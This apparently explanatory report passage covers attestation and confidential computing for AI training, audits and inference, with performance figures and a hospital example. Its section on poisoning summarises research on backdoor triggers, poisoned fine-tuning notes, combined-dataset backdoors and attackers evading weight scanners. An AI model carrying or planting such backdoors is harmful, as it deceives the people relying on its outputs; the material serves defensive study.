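Individual predictions were a different matter. The models answered so quickly that a hardware signature for each answer added between 40% and nearly 4,000%. Signing with a key that the hardware had attested once brought this down to between 17% and 117%, going by the measured times. (The published table gives these figures as 0.17% to 1.17%, apparently because it prints ratios as percentages.)

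### Atlas and the history of a pipeline

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the idea from separate cards to a whole pipeline. When a step finishes, a program called the attestation client signs a statement containing digests of the step's inputs and outputs, measurements of the machine, and the hash of each input's own statement. In the hospital's chain, the quantisation statement would contain a hash of the fine-tuning statement, so nobody could later attach a different history to the same weights.

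The prototype runs beside Kubeflow, an open-source tool for managing machine learning pipelines, so developers need to change little of their training code. It stores the statements as C2PA manifests in a modified version of the Rekor log and takes its hardware evidence from Intel TDX. Before a step accepts an input, the verification service checks the signatures and expected digests, then the record of the step that produced the input, then the earlier history as far back as the user's policy requires.

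Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, and a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results. The reranker tests ran on Intel Xeon processors and used base models of about 2 billion parameters. Training took up to 8% longer, mostly because writing the manifests takes time. The researchers call the performance tests preliminary and don't report the running times behind the 8% figure, so it is weak evidence of how much a larger job would slow down.

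Atlas protects only the CPU side and leaves GPU attestation to future work. *PAL\*M* also criticizes Atlas for hashing each dataset as a whole file. When training software reads single records from disk in random order, the data could change after it is checked but before it is used.

### Attested training on a confidential GPU

*PAL\*M* attested training on a confidential GPU, a single H100 with 94 GB of memory attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. The researchers trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on the BookCorpus collection of books in nearly seven hours. They also used LoRA, a method that trains only an adapter, to fine-tune three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 examples. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, took about four and a half hours. They then quantised Llama 3.1 8B in a separate attested step.

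The researchers attested both full training and adapter training, but the model they fully trained was more than 500 times smaller than the hospital's. The results show that the method works on real hardware, though they provide little evidence about runs that need several servers.

For datasets read in random order, the software hashes each record with its position as it loads the record, and multiplies the hashes into a running product. Like Sentry's running sum, the product is the same whatever order the records are read in. Including the position exposes an operator who returns record 7 when the software asked for record 3. This method takes around 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so the relative slowdown depends on how much other work each record involves. If the dataset fits in the virtual machine's protected memory, the software can hash it once with SHA-256 instead.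 The table compares the two methods.

| Attested task | Extra time, data in protected memory | Extra time, data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Quantising Llama 3.1 8B (no dataset) | 5.1% | – |

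These percentages show how much longer each task takes with the measurements than without them on the same confidential machine. They are higher than the published figures because *PAL\*M* divides the extra time by the total time instead of the baseline, which turns 60% into 38%. Its headline figure of under 11% for common operations is therefore slightly too low for the MMLU test.

The hospital could probably use the faster method, since even a large collection of notes is small compared with a model. If it had to read the notes from disk, 100,000 of them would add four minutes to each pass.

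The running product can't match the ordinary digest that the hospital signed, so *PAL\*M* uses another attested operation to calculate both values from the same data and sign the pair. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, so the full collection would take about nine hours. The owner needs to run the operation only once for each version of a dataset.

The researchers also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that an attacker who controls the host and the network can't forge or replay the evidence. The proof treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, and the threat model excludes physical attacks. The proof would therefore not cover the borrowed GPU in TEE.fail.

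### Why training is harder to attest than inference

Unlike a server that answers questions with one fixed set of weights, a training job keeps changing its weights, and the data often changes before the job starts. The hospital might remove names from its notes, drop duplicates, convert the text to tokens and join the tokens into sequences of equal length, as *PAL\*M* did with BookCorpus. The records that reach the GPU then no longer match the digests that the clinics signed. Data preparation therefore has to be attested as a separate step. Otherwise the operator could add extra notes between the signed export and the training run.

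Long training jobs also save checkpoints so that a crash doesn't destroy days of work. With Adam, a common training algorithm, software typically keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages, or 12 bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint of the hospital's model would then take up about 840 GB on the operator's disks. A signed digest can show that a checkpoint was altered, but not that it is out of date. If the server crashed on day four, the operator could restart from day two's checkpoint, and the signature would still be valid. The operator could also train twice from the same checkpoint with different data and keep whichever model it preferred.

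The hospital's key service could prevent this by storing the digest of the latest checkpoint and releasing keys only to a machine that resumes from it. The software would also have to save the running product over the dataset with each checkpoint. Otherwise, the final value would cover only the notes used since the crash. Atlas records which dataset led to each checkpoint and which checkpoint led to each model, so an auditor could at least see that a run had branched if the log contained both branches.

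A job spread over many servers is harder still. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change based on its part of a batch, and the machines then combine their results. One altered contribution therefore affects the weights everywhere. A run on 16 servers with eight GPUs each would depend on 16 CPU quotes and 128 GPU reports. The servers would have to check one another before exchanging anything, and again whenever a technician replaced a failed server. Spoczynski and colleagues leave such runs to future work. *PAL\*M* suggests that every machine could sign for its share of the data and that a verifier could multiply the products together, but leaves open what to do about a compromised machine.

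The hospital may be able to avoid this difficulty by fine-tuning an adapter on a single eight-GPU server. The developer of a large base model doesn't have that option, which helps explain why the hospital's chain starts with a signature rather than attested training.

Training is also hard to repeat exactly, partly because computers round when they add. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs may add thousands of numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and each small difference changes the calculations that follow, so two honest runs can end with different weights and completely different digests. The hospital therefore can't recreate a lost fine-tuning statement by training again. Quantisation is easier to repeat. With fixed settings and software that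 always calculates in the same order, the hospital could redo that step on its own hardware and compare the results.

### Attestable Audits

A test score can be another link in the chain. The hospital could have an outside laboratory test its model, but the laboratory may want to keep its questions secret, and the hospital doesn't want to hand over weights that may have memorised patient notes. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for two parties in this position:

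1. A TEE starts from a public software image. Once both parties have checked its attestation, the model's owner sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
3. It signs the digests of the model, test program and questions together with the score, and publishes this statement in a transparency log.
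4. When the model goes into service, another TEE compares the loaded weights with the digest in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with evidence that links it to the model, the question and the score.

The last step makes the result useful to someone who wasn't involved in the test, because without it a company could have one model audited and serve a different one.

The prototype ran only on CPUs, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which limited Schnabl and colleagues to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In the enclave, the model scored 51.4% on MMLU, produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The 16-bit model on an ordinary L40S GPU scored 58.9%, produced 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. The headline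 figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the CPU without an enclave relative to the GPU.

A confidential GPU removes most of this handicap. In *PAL\*M*, the same 8-billion-parameter model ran unquantised on an H100 and completed an attested MMLU test in about eight minutes.

Schnabl and colleagues include an attested quantisation step, so that an owner can have a small version of a model audited and serve the full one. They treat the audit of the small version as a valid approximation, but the attestation proves only that the small version was made from the full model. Their own scores for the two versions differ by 7.5 percentage points. The hospital should have the laboratory test the exact version it plans to serve.

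They also suggest running an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which evidence to trust. This protects the score against a flaw in one product, but it makes the weights and questions harder to keep secret, since they would leak if any one of the TEEs failed.

An attested score can still mislead if the owner had several tries. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study reporting that one AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. Each of those results could have carried valid evidence. To prevent this, the auditor could insist on publishing every run, or agree on the model's digest before the test.

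### The Tinfoil and Pour Demain trial

Some tests require access to a model's internals as well as its answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) stresses that auditors need to understand these internals to uncover hidden risks. An auditor might record a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates) or change them to see how the answer changes. AI companies are reluctant to allow this because it could expose their models' weights.

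*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, June 2026) describes a trial by Tinfoil and Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Under the design, the model's owner supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the test, and both check the attestation before the test runs. Controls on the output limit what the auditor can take away. The trial used vllm-lens as its test software, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs.

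Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s in confidential mode. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would need 1,488 GB, more than the eight GPUs hold, so the trial probably used a lower-precision version. Confidential mode slowed the model by 33.4% when it was instrumented and by 6.7% in normal use. Almost all of the difference came from sending operations to the GPU one at a time, which the instrumentation library requires, rather than from copying the activations.

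The trial showed that an auditor's tools can run inside a confidential environment on a very large model at a tolerable speed. It didn't test whether a company would trust the setup with secret weights, because GLM-5.1's weights are public. McCann-Sayles and Verma report running times but no audit findings, and they don't publish an attestation report that an outsider could check. Tinfoil also sells the platform.

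The output controls matter as much as the TEE in such a test. A typical layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. If an auditor could export both *x* and *y* for as many independent inputs as *x* has entries, they could put the inputs in a matrix *X* and the outputs in a matrix *Y* and solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

For a matrix with 8,192 inputs, like many in Llama 3.1 70B, 8,192 tokens would be enough, or about 6,000 words. Rounding would make the result slightly less exact. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes combining confidential computing with a standard interface for the measurements and controls on what leaves the system, which limit how much an auditor could extract.

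### A test with secrets on both sides

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August 2026 that Google had piloted such an evaluation on a model with secret weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Both tests used a confidential H100 on Google Cloud. A 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public.

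Each side needs to know what the software in the TEE will do with its secrets, but the owner's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for scoring it may be secret too. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code from the other. The hidden parts may call only approved functions that can't send data over a network, such as PyTorch's addition. The code runs only after both parties approve it. The rest of the software, apart from the chip maker's firmware, comes from public source code that anyone can rebuild to get the same measurements.

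The weak point is that Google both owned the model and operated the machines. TEE.fail and DDRop showed that an attacker with physical access can break the guarantees without the chip maker's help, whereas Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google not to attack its own servers, though they were still much better protected than if they had sent Google the prompts in plaintext. Running the test in another company's data centre would protect the evaluators better, but Google would then have to trust that company with Gemini's weights.

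## What the protections cost in speed

The hospital also needs to know how many GPUs to rent and how long a server takes to start. Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Hang Yin and Kevin Wang of Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The GPU doesn't encrypt its memory, so it has nothing to decrypt while it works. The delays come from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs.

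### Copies, commands and links

Asad and Grunseid measured these delays in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each test with and without protection on the same server, with the same disks and B200 GPUs, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection. They restarted the machine between runs because, in an early test, previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state that made a 2% slowdown look like 16%. These controls make their comparisons more reliable than most, but both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits from low figures.

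In one study, copies from the CPU to a B200 ran at about 10 GB/s in confidential mode, because only one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed to 5.4 GB/s. Elsewhere the study gives 3.5 GB/s in confidential mode and 51.6 GB/s with the mode off, and doesn't explain why the confidential figure differs from the earlier 10 GB/s. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB/s on a B300 and 10.0 GB/s on an H200, which supports the 10 GB/s figure. They reached 34 GB/s on the B300 by running several processes, each with its own CUDA context (a working session with the GPU).

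Commands are a less obvious cost. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, called a kernel, the command crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. The difference adds up because a language model writes one token at a time, and each step can need almost 200 submissions:

extra time per step = submissions per step × 12 microseconds

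With eight requests at once, a 9-billion-parameter model produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection, or one step every 4.5 milliseconds. About 185 submissions would add 2.3 milliseconds to each step and reduce the speed to roughly 1,180 tokens per second, which matches the 1,179 measured with protection. Asad and Grunseid partly worked backward from the slowdown to the number of submissions, so the match is not an independent test. On a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, each submission took about 31 microseconds.

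A CUDA graph avoids most of this slowdown by recording a series of operations so that the CPU can submit them all at once. In a test program that imitated a language model, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Encryption also slows communication between GPUs. It reduced the bandwidth for copies over NVLink by 11% to 18%. The speed of all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs combine their partial results, fell 16%, from 185 to 156 GB/s, though the study reports this as a 10% loss. Very small messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

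### Under 1% or nearly 40%

The same hardware can lose anywhere from almost none to more than a third of its speed, depending mainly on the program that serves the model. The table shows Asad and Grunseid's main results for SGLang, a widely used serving program, and for training.

| B200 GPUs | Job | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | about 35% to 39% of throughput |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B at 4 bits, patched SGLang | under 1% of throughput |
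| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | about 1.5% of throughput |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | about 3% of throughput |
| 8 | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters at 16 bits | 10% to 13% more time |

Standard SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, SGLang has to wait for the copy. With 64 requests at once, Qwen3-8B produced 6,805 tokens per second instead of 11,137, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

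The patched version runs the copy in a separate thread, so the main program can continue. The 72-billion-parameter model then lost less than 1% with up to 32 requests at once, although one of ten other combinations of input and output length lost 6.5%. The patch's effect is smaller than the table suggests, because a larger model takes longer over each step and would have lost a smaller share anyway. But in another single-GPU test, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, so most of the gain seems to come from the patch.

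Yin and Wang found a similar problem in vLLM, another serving program, but traced it to a different cause. In their test, 1,138 small copies took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32, which accounted for nearly all the lost time. They ruled out the time spent submitting commands as the cause, whereas Asad and Grunseid blame it for vLLM's slowdown. The two teams used different models and loads, so both explanations could be right. Either way, software that interacts with the GPU less often should slow down less.

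The loss of speed with several GPUs depends on how much data they exchange. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. Splitting it across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

Training loses more speed because it needs more communication. The 41-billion-parameter model's time per step rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds with 16-bit arithmetic, and from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds with 8-bit arithmetic, a 24% increase. Before servers with encrypted NVLink were available, researchers had to simulate this slowdown. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) added encryption to ordinary GPUs and also identified transfers between GPUs as the bottleneck.

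### Why the studies disagree

Schambach and colleagues reported much larger losses when they tested EnclaveX. They ran Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights on one H200 and gave it 128 tokens of input for each 128 tokens of output. The throughput overhead of confidential mode was 62.8% with one request at a time and fell to 35.0% at a batch size of 64. EnclaveX's own software added no measurable delay.

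The GPU probably didn't produce 62.8% fewer tokens, because that would have increased the time between tokens by about 169%, and the largest reported increase is 73.9%. If these percentages are the lost throughput divided by the confidential speed instead of the normal speed, the GPU produced about 39% fewer tokens at the small batch size and 26% fewer at the large one. That result would be similar to the one for Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang.

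The earlier *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported seemingly far more encouraging results, with an overhead below 7% for most typical requests and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model. However, its table gives 8.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. The large model's overhead was close to zero because the software was very slow. At 4 bits on an H100, the model produced about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, confidential mode added about 0.55 milliseconds to a 7.6-millisecond step. The same delay would add only 0.14% to a 400-millisecond step, so hospitals with faster software shouldn't expect near-zero overhead.

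The table converts each result, where possible, to the share of normal throughput lost.

| Study | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | 8 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 7 billion | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 8 billion | 26% to 39% (inferred) |
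| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300 | 26 to 35 billion, unpatched | 13% to 28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 397 billion, patched | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Batch size and input length account for part of the spread. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank as both grew, because the GPU did more computation for each exchange with the CPU.

Model size is a less reliable guide. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a greater loss for their larger model. But that model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so it may do less calculation per step than the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Yin and Wang also found greater losses for mixtures of experts (25% to 28%) than for dense models (13% to 14%), which use all their weights for every token.

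The percentage slowdown is also larger on faster GPUs, because the calculation takes less time while the delay stays about the same. One setup in *The Serialized Bridge* lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

The reported slowdown depends on the choice of baseline. Yin and Wang turned off a vLLM setting that overlaps copying with calculation, which raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They compare this with 4,153 for an unprotected GPU with the setting off, and conclude that the loss is about 1%. But an operator without confidential mode would leave the setting on and get 4,522, and compared with that figure the loss is 9%. Zhu and colleagues describe switching the GPU's protection on and off, but don't make clear whether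 their baseline still ran in a confidential virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues used an ordinary virtual machine as their baseline, so their figures include the CPU's share of the slowdown.

### How much capacity to rent

NVIDIA's B300 test with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output is the closest match to the hospital's workload, since a discharge note is much shorter than the records it draws on. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 3.6% in that test. The loss would be larger for shorter answers. With 1,024 tokens of input on eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a large amount of encrypted data while they read the input, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

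Both tests used mixture-of-experts models, whereas the hospital's model is dense. None of these studies included a dense 70-billion-parameter model running at 16 bits across several confidential GPUs. For planning, a reasonable guess is a loss of around 5% with patched software. Wang and colleagues suggest 15% to 25% extra capacity for a single H100. They also found that confidential mode can lower the number of simultaneous requests a server can handle. Their 30-billion-parameter model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 without protection.

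The hospital might avoid encrypted traffic between GPUs altogether by putting a full copy of the model on each one. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so each of the eight GPUs could hold the 140 GB model with about 40 GB left for requests. Long patient records could fill that space quickly, in which case two copies, each split across four GPUs, would be a sensible compromise.

Clinicians may notice the integrity checks more than the encryption. If a draft normally takes 20 seconds, a 5% slowdown from encryption adds about one second. If the hospital checks the weights every 30 seconds and holds each draft until the next check, the wait adds 15 seconds on average. The hospital could instead run a check as soon as each draft is ready, and that check should take a fraction of a second.

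### Starting the server

At 10 GB/s, sending 140 GB to one GPU takes 14 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds without encryption. Inefficient loading software can make loading a model take far longer than the transfer. Yin and Wang loaded a 63 GB model onto a confidential B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and in 8.4 seconds with their own, which prepares several CUDA contexts in advance. At the same rates, the hospital's 140 GB model would take 10.6 minutes or 18 seconds. Yin and Wang call the difference a 34-fold slowdown, but it comes from the software rather than the protection, because both loaders ran in confidential mode.

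The hospital also has to hash the weights. In *PAL\*M*, hashing 5.47 GB on the CPU of a confidential machine took 3.06 seconds. At that rate, 140 GB would take 78 seconds. Sentry's estimated speed on a GPU without confidential mode suggests that eight GPUs could hash the same 140 GB in about 0.2 seconds.

Attestation is quick by comparison. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for a virtual machine and one GPU, plus 0.015 seconds for the application. Their verifier ran on the same server and already had the certificates it needed, so a hospital in another city would wait slightly longer. Checking eight GPUs one after another might take about 9 seconds.

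A confidential virtual machine also starts more slowly. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports a startup time of 8.3 seconds, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary virtual machine. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites an increase of up to 394% on Intel TDX, which would turn 3.7 seconds into about 18.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Evidence |
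|---|---|---|---|
| Start the virtual machine | 8 s | 18 s | Quick case measured without a GPU, slow case extrapolated |
| Attest the machine and GPUs | 1.2 s | 9 s | Quick case measured with one GPU, slow case extrapolated to eight |
| Hash the weights | 0.2 s on GPUs | 78 s on the CPU | Both extrapolated |
| Load the weights | 18 s | 634 s | Both extrapolated from a 63 GB model on one GPU |
| Total | about 28 s | about 12 minutes | Extrapolated |

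The hospital's design falls between these cases because dm-verity hashes the weights on the CPU. With the fast loader, it would start in about 1 minute 45 seconds. Hashing while loading, or sending an eighth of the model to each GPU at the same time, could shorten this. But a first start would probably take longer, because the estimate leaves out decrypting the disk image and sending the key, and the fast loader's time comes from a "warm" run.

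Slow loading matters most to a company that often switches models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested one H100 that alternated between three models in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because the models loaded faster. Once loaded, a model processed requests at about the same rate in both modes.

None of these studies timed the whole chain, from checking a developer's signature to delivering the first attested answer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system for running AI agents on confidential CPUs and GPUs that is designed to shorten the part of that chain that repeats with each request. Each user attests the platform only once. Omega measures the model and the agent's code at first use and keeps the digests in protected memory, so later requests only need new measurements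 of the input, the user's policy and the answer.

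## What remains unproven when every check passes

Suppose the hospital sets all this up, the signatures are valid, the hardware has no flaws, and every draft arrives with complete evidence of the files and machine that produced it. The hospital still doesn't know whether those files were safe to use. It also has to trust a few parties, above all the chip makers, whose honesty none of the checks can test.

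### Poison that arrives before the signature

An attacker who can add text to a model's training data doesn't need to alter the model afterwards. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish.

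The researchers measured the change in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

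Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the study didn't test whether the backdoors from the first experiment survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that such training can remove much of the effect of a subtler poison, planted comments that favour one name over another. After instruction training, its smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and its models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

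The hospital's own fine-tuning is more exposed to poisoning because no further training follows it. A doctor at one of the clinics could write ten poisoned notes in an ordinary week. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the attacker's chosen behaviour on the targeted task 38.8% of the time, averaged over the models it tested. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the originals.

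No digest would reveal the ten poisoned notes, because the signed file contains them. When the clinic exports them with its other notes, the running sum will match only if all ten reach the GPU. An attested training machine will correctly record the export's digest, and the fine-tuned model will have a valid history. If somebody later finds the poison, they can use that history to identify every model trained on the export.

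Inspecting each clinic's data separately may not help either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. No training example contained a German word. One clinic's export could therefore look harmless, even in a trial training run, yet create a backdoor once the hospital merged it with another clinic's, so the hospital should test the model trained on the merged data.

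Scanning the finished weights is another option. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that can find part of a trigger phrase without running the model. But an attacker who knew which weights the method scanned made it fail on all 16 models without weakening the backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors, even with full access to the model and its training data. That proof covers one specialised training method. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models whose developers scramble the finished program with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation. Developers don't normally do this, so everyday backdoors may still be detectable,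 but the theorems make it unlikely that anyone will build a scanner that can certify every model as clean.

### Who decides which digest is right

Every check needs an expected value that somebody has to choose. The hospital chooses it for its own fine-tuned model. For an open base model, anyone can test the weights that the digest identifies.

Attestation proves less when the model is closed. Suppose a clinic buys a discharge-note service from a company that keeps its weights secret, and the company's attested server has reported the digest a6d8…42f1 every day since January. The clinic can confirm that the model hasn't changed in that time and that other customers get the same one, but it can't tell whether this is the large model in the company's brochure or a cheaper one that the company has served from the start.

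Closed server code causes the same difficulty. If outsiders can't read the source behind a measurement, they can't tell whether the program copies each request to a log. Publishing source code that anyone can rebuild, as in the double-blind evaluations, solves this for code, but few companies will publish valuable weights. The clinic therefore needs somebody it trusts to examine the weights and sign a statement about their digest. The attested audits do part of this by tying a test score to a digest, although the score covers only what the auditor thought to test.

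The clinic can't arrange any of this by itself. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted models, 50 of which proposed defences. They point out that a customer can neither switch on a TEE nor check its attestation unless the provider allows it. None of the ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider worked without the provider's cooperation. Customers could adopt only six defences against the provider on their own. Five disguise sensitive text in a request or leave it out, and the sixth is a statistical test of which model is answering.

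Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. For now, the clinic has to ask for that ability in its contract.

### Trust in the chip makers

The hospital cannot test its assumption that the hardware is sound. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys, firmware and resistance to side channels. If NVIDIA released GPU firmware with a serious bug, the firmware would still match NVIDIA's own reference values. If an insider at Intel certified a key for a processor that doesn't exist, quotes signed with that key would pass verification. The bug is more likely than the false certification, but a government could order a company to do either.

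The CPU and the GPU both handle the data unencrypted, so a failure in either could expose it, even if the two chips come from different companies. Publishing the firmware's source code would help outsiders find bugs, but they would still have to trust that the chip matches its design.

The alternatives are to check the computation itself or to test the model's answers. Some of these methods remove only the GPU maker from the trusted computing base, and others remove every chip maker. They mostly protect the correctness of the answer and do little to keep the notes private.

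### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which takes much longer to do than to check. Suppose an untrusted GPU receives matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*, which it claims is their product. In a test named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, the checker picks a secret vector *r* of random zeros and ones and tests whether

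A(Br) = Cr

If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. If it is wrong, the difference *D* = *C* − *AB* has at least one nonzero entry, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is *d* times *r*ⱼ plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. Switching *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong answer therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2. It passes *k* tests, each with a new random vector, with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 tests.

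For example, let *A* have rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 2) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (11, 7) and (19, 18), but the GPU returns 20 in place of 18. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (11, 19) | (11, 19) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (7, 18) | (7, 20) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (18, 37) | (18, 39) | Fails |

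A Freivalds test takes less computation than the matrix multiplication it checks because it multiplies matrices by a vector instead of by each other. In Llama 3.1 70B, multiplying the data for 4,096 tokens by one of its 8,192 by 28,672 weight matrices takes about 962 billion multiplications. One Freivalds test takes 386 million, about 2,500 times fewer. A CPU's TEE could therefore give the multiplication to any fast GPU and check the result itself.

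An attacker who controls the GPU must not learn *r* in advance, or they could choose an error that the check misses. Even without *r*, they could read patient data sent to the GPU unmasked. Slalom, an early system that Zhou and colleagues describe, hides the input *X* by adding a random matrix *R* before sending it to the GPU. The GPU returns (*X* + *R*)*W*, and the TEE subtracts *RW*, which it calculated beforehand, to get *XW*. The weights *W* are still exposed on the GPU.

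Freivalds' test requires exact arithmetic, and language models normally use rounded numbers. An honest GPU's result will differ slightly from the TEE's, so the exact test would reject it. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, solve this in a system called VeriAttn by drawing the entries of *r* from a normal distribution and allowing a tolerance ε, which they set from honest runs. If the worst row of *D* has length σ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), a wrong result passes with a probability of at most

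2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance passes one test about 8% of the time and five tests about three times in a million. An error the size of the tolerance can pass five tests 15% of the time, so small errors often get through.

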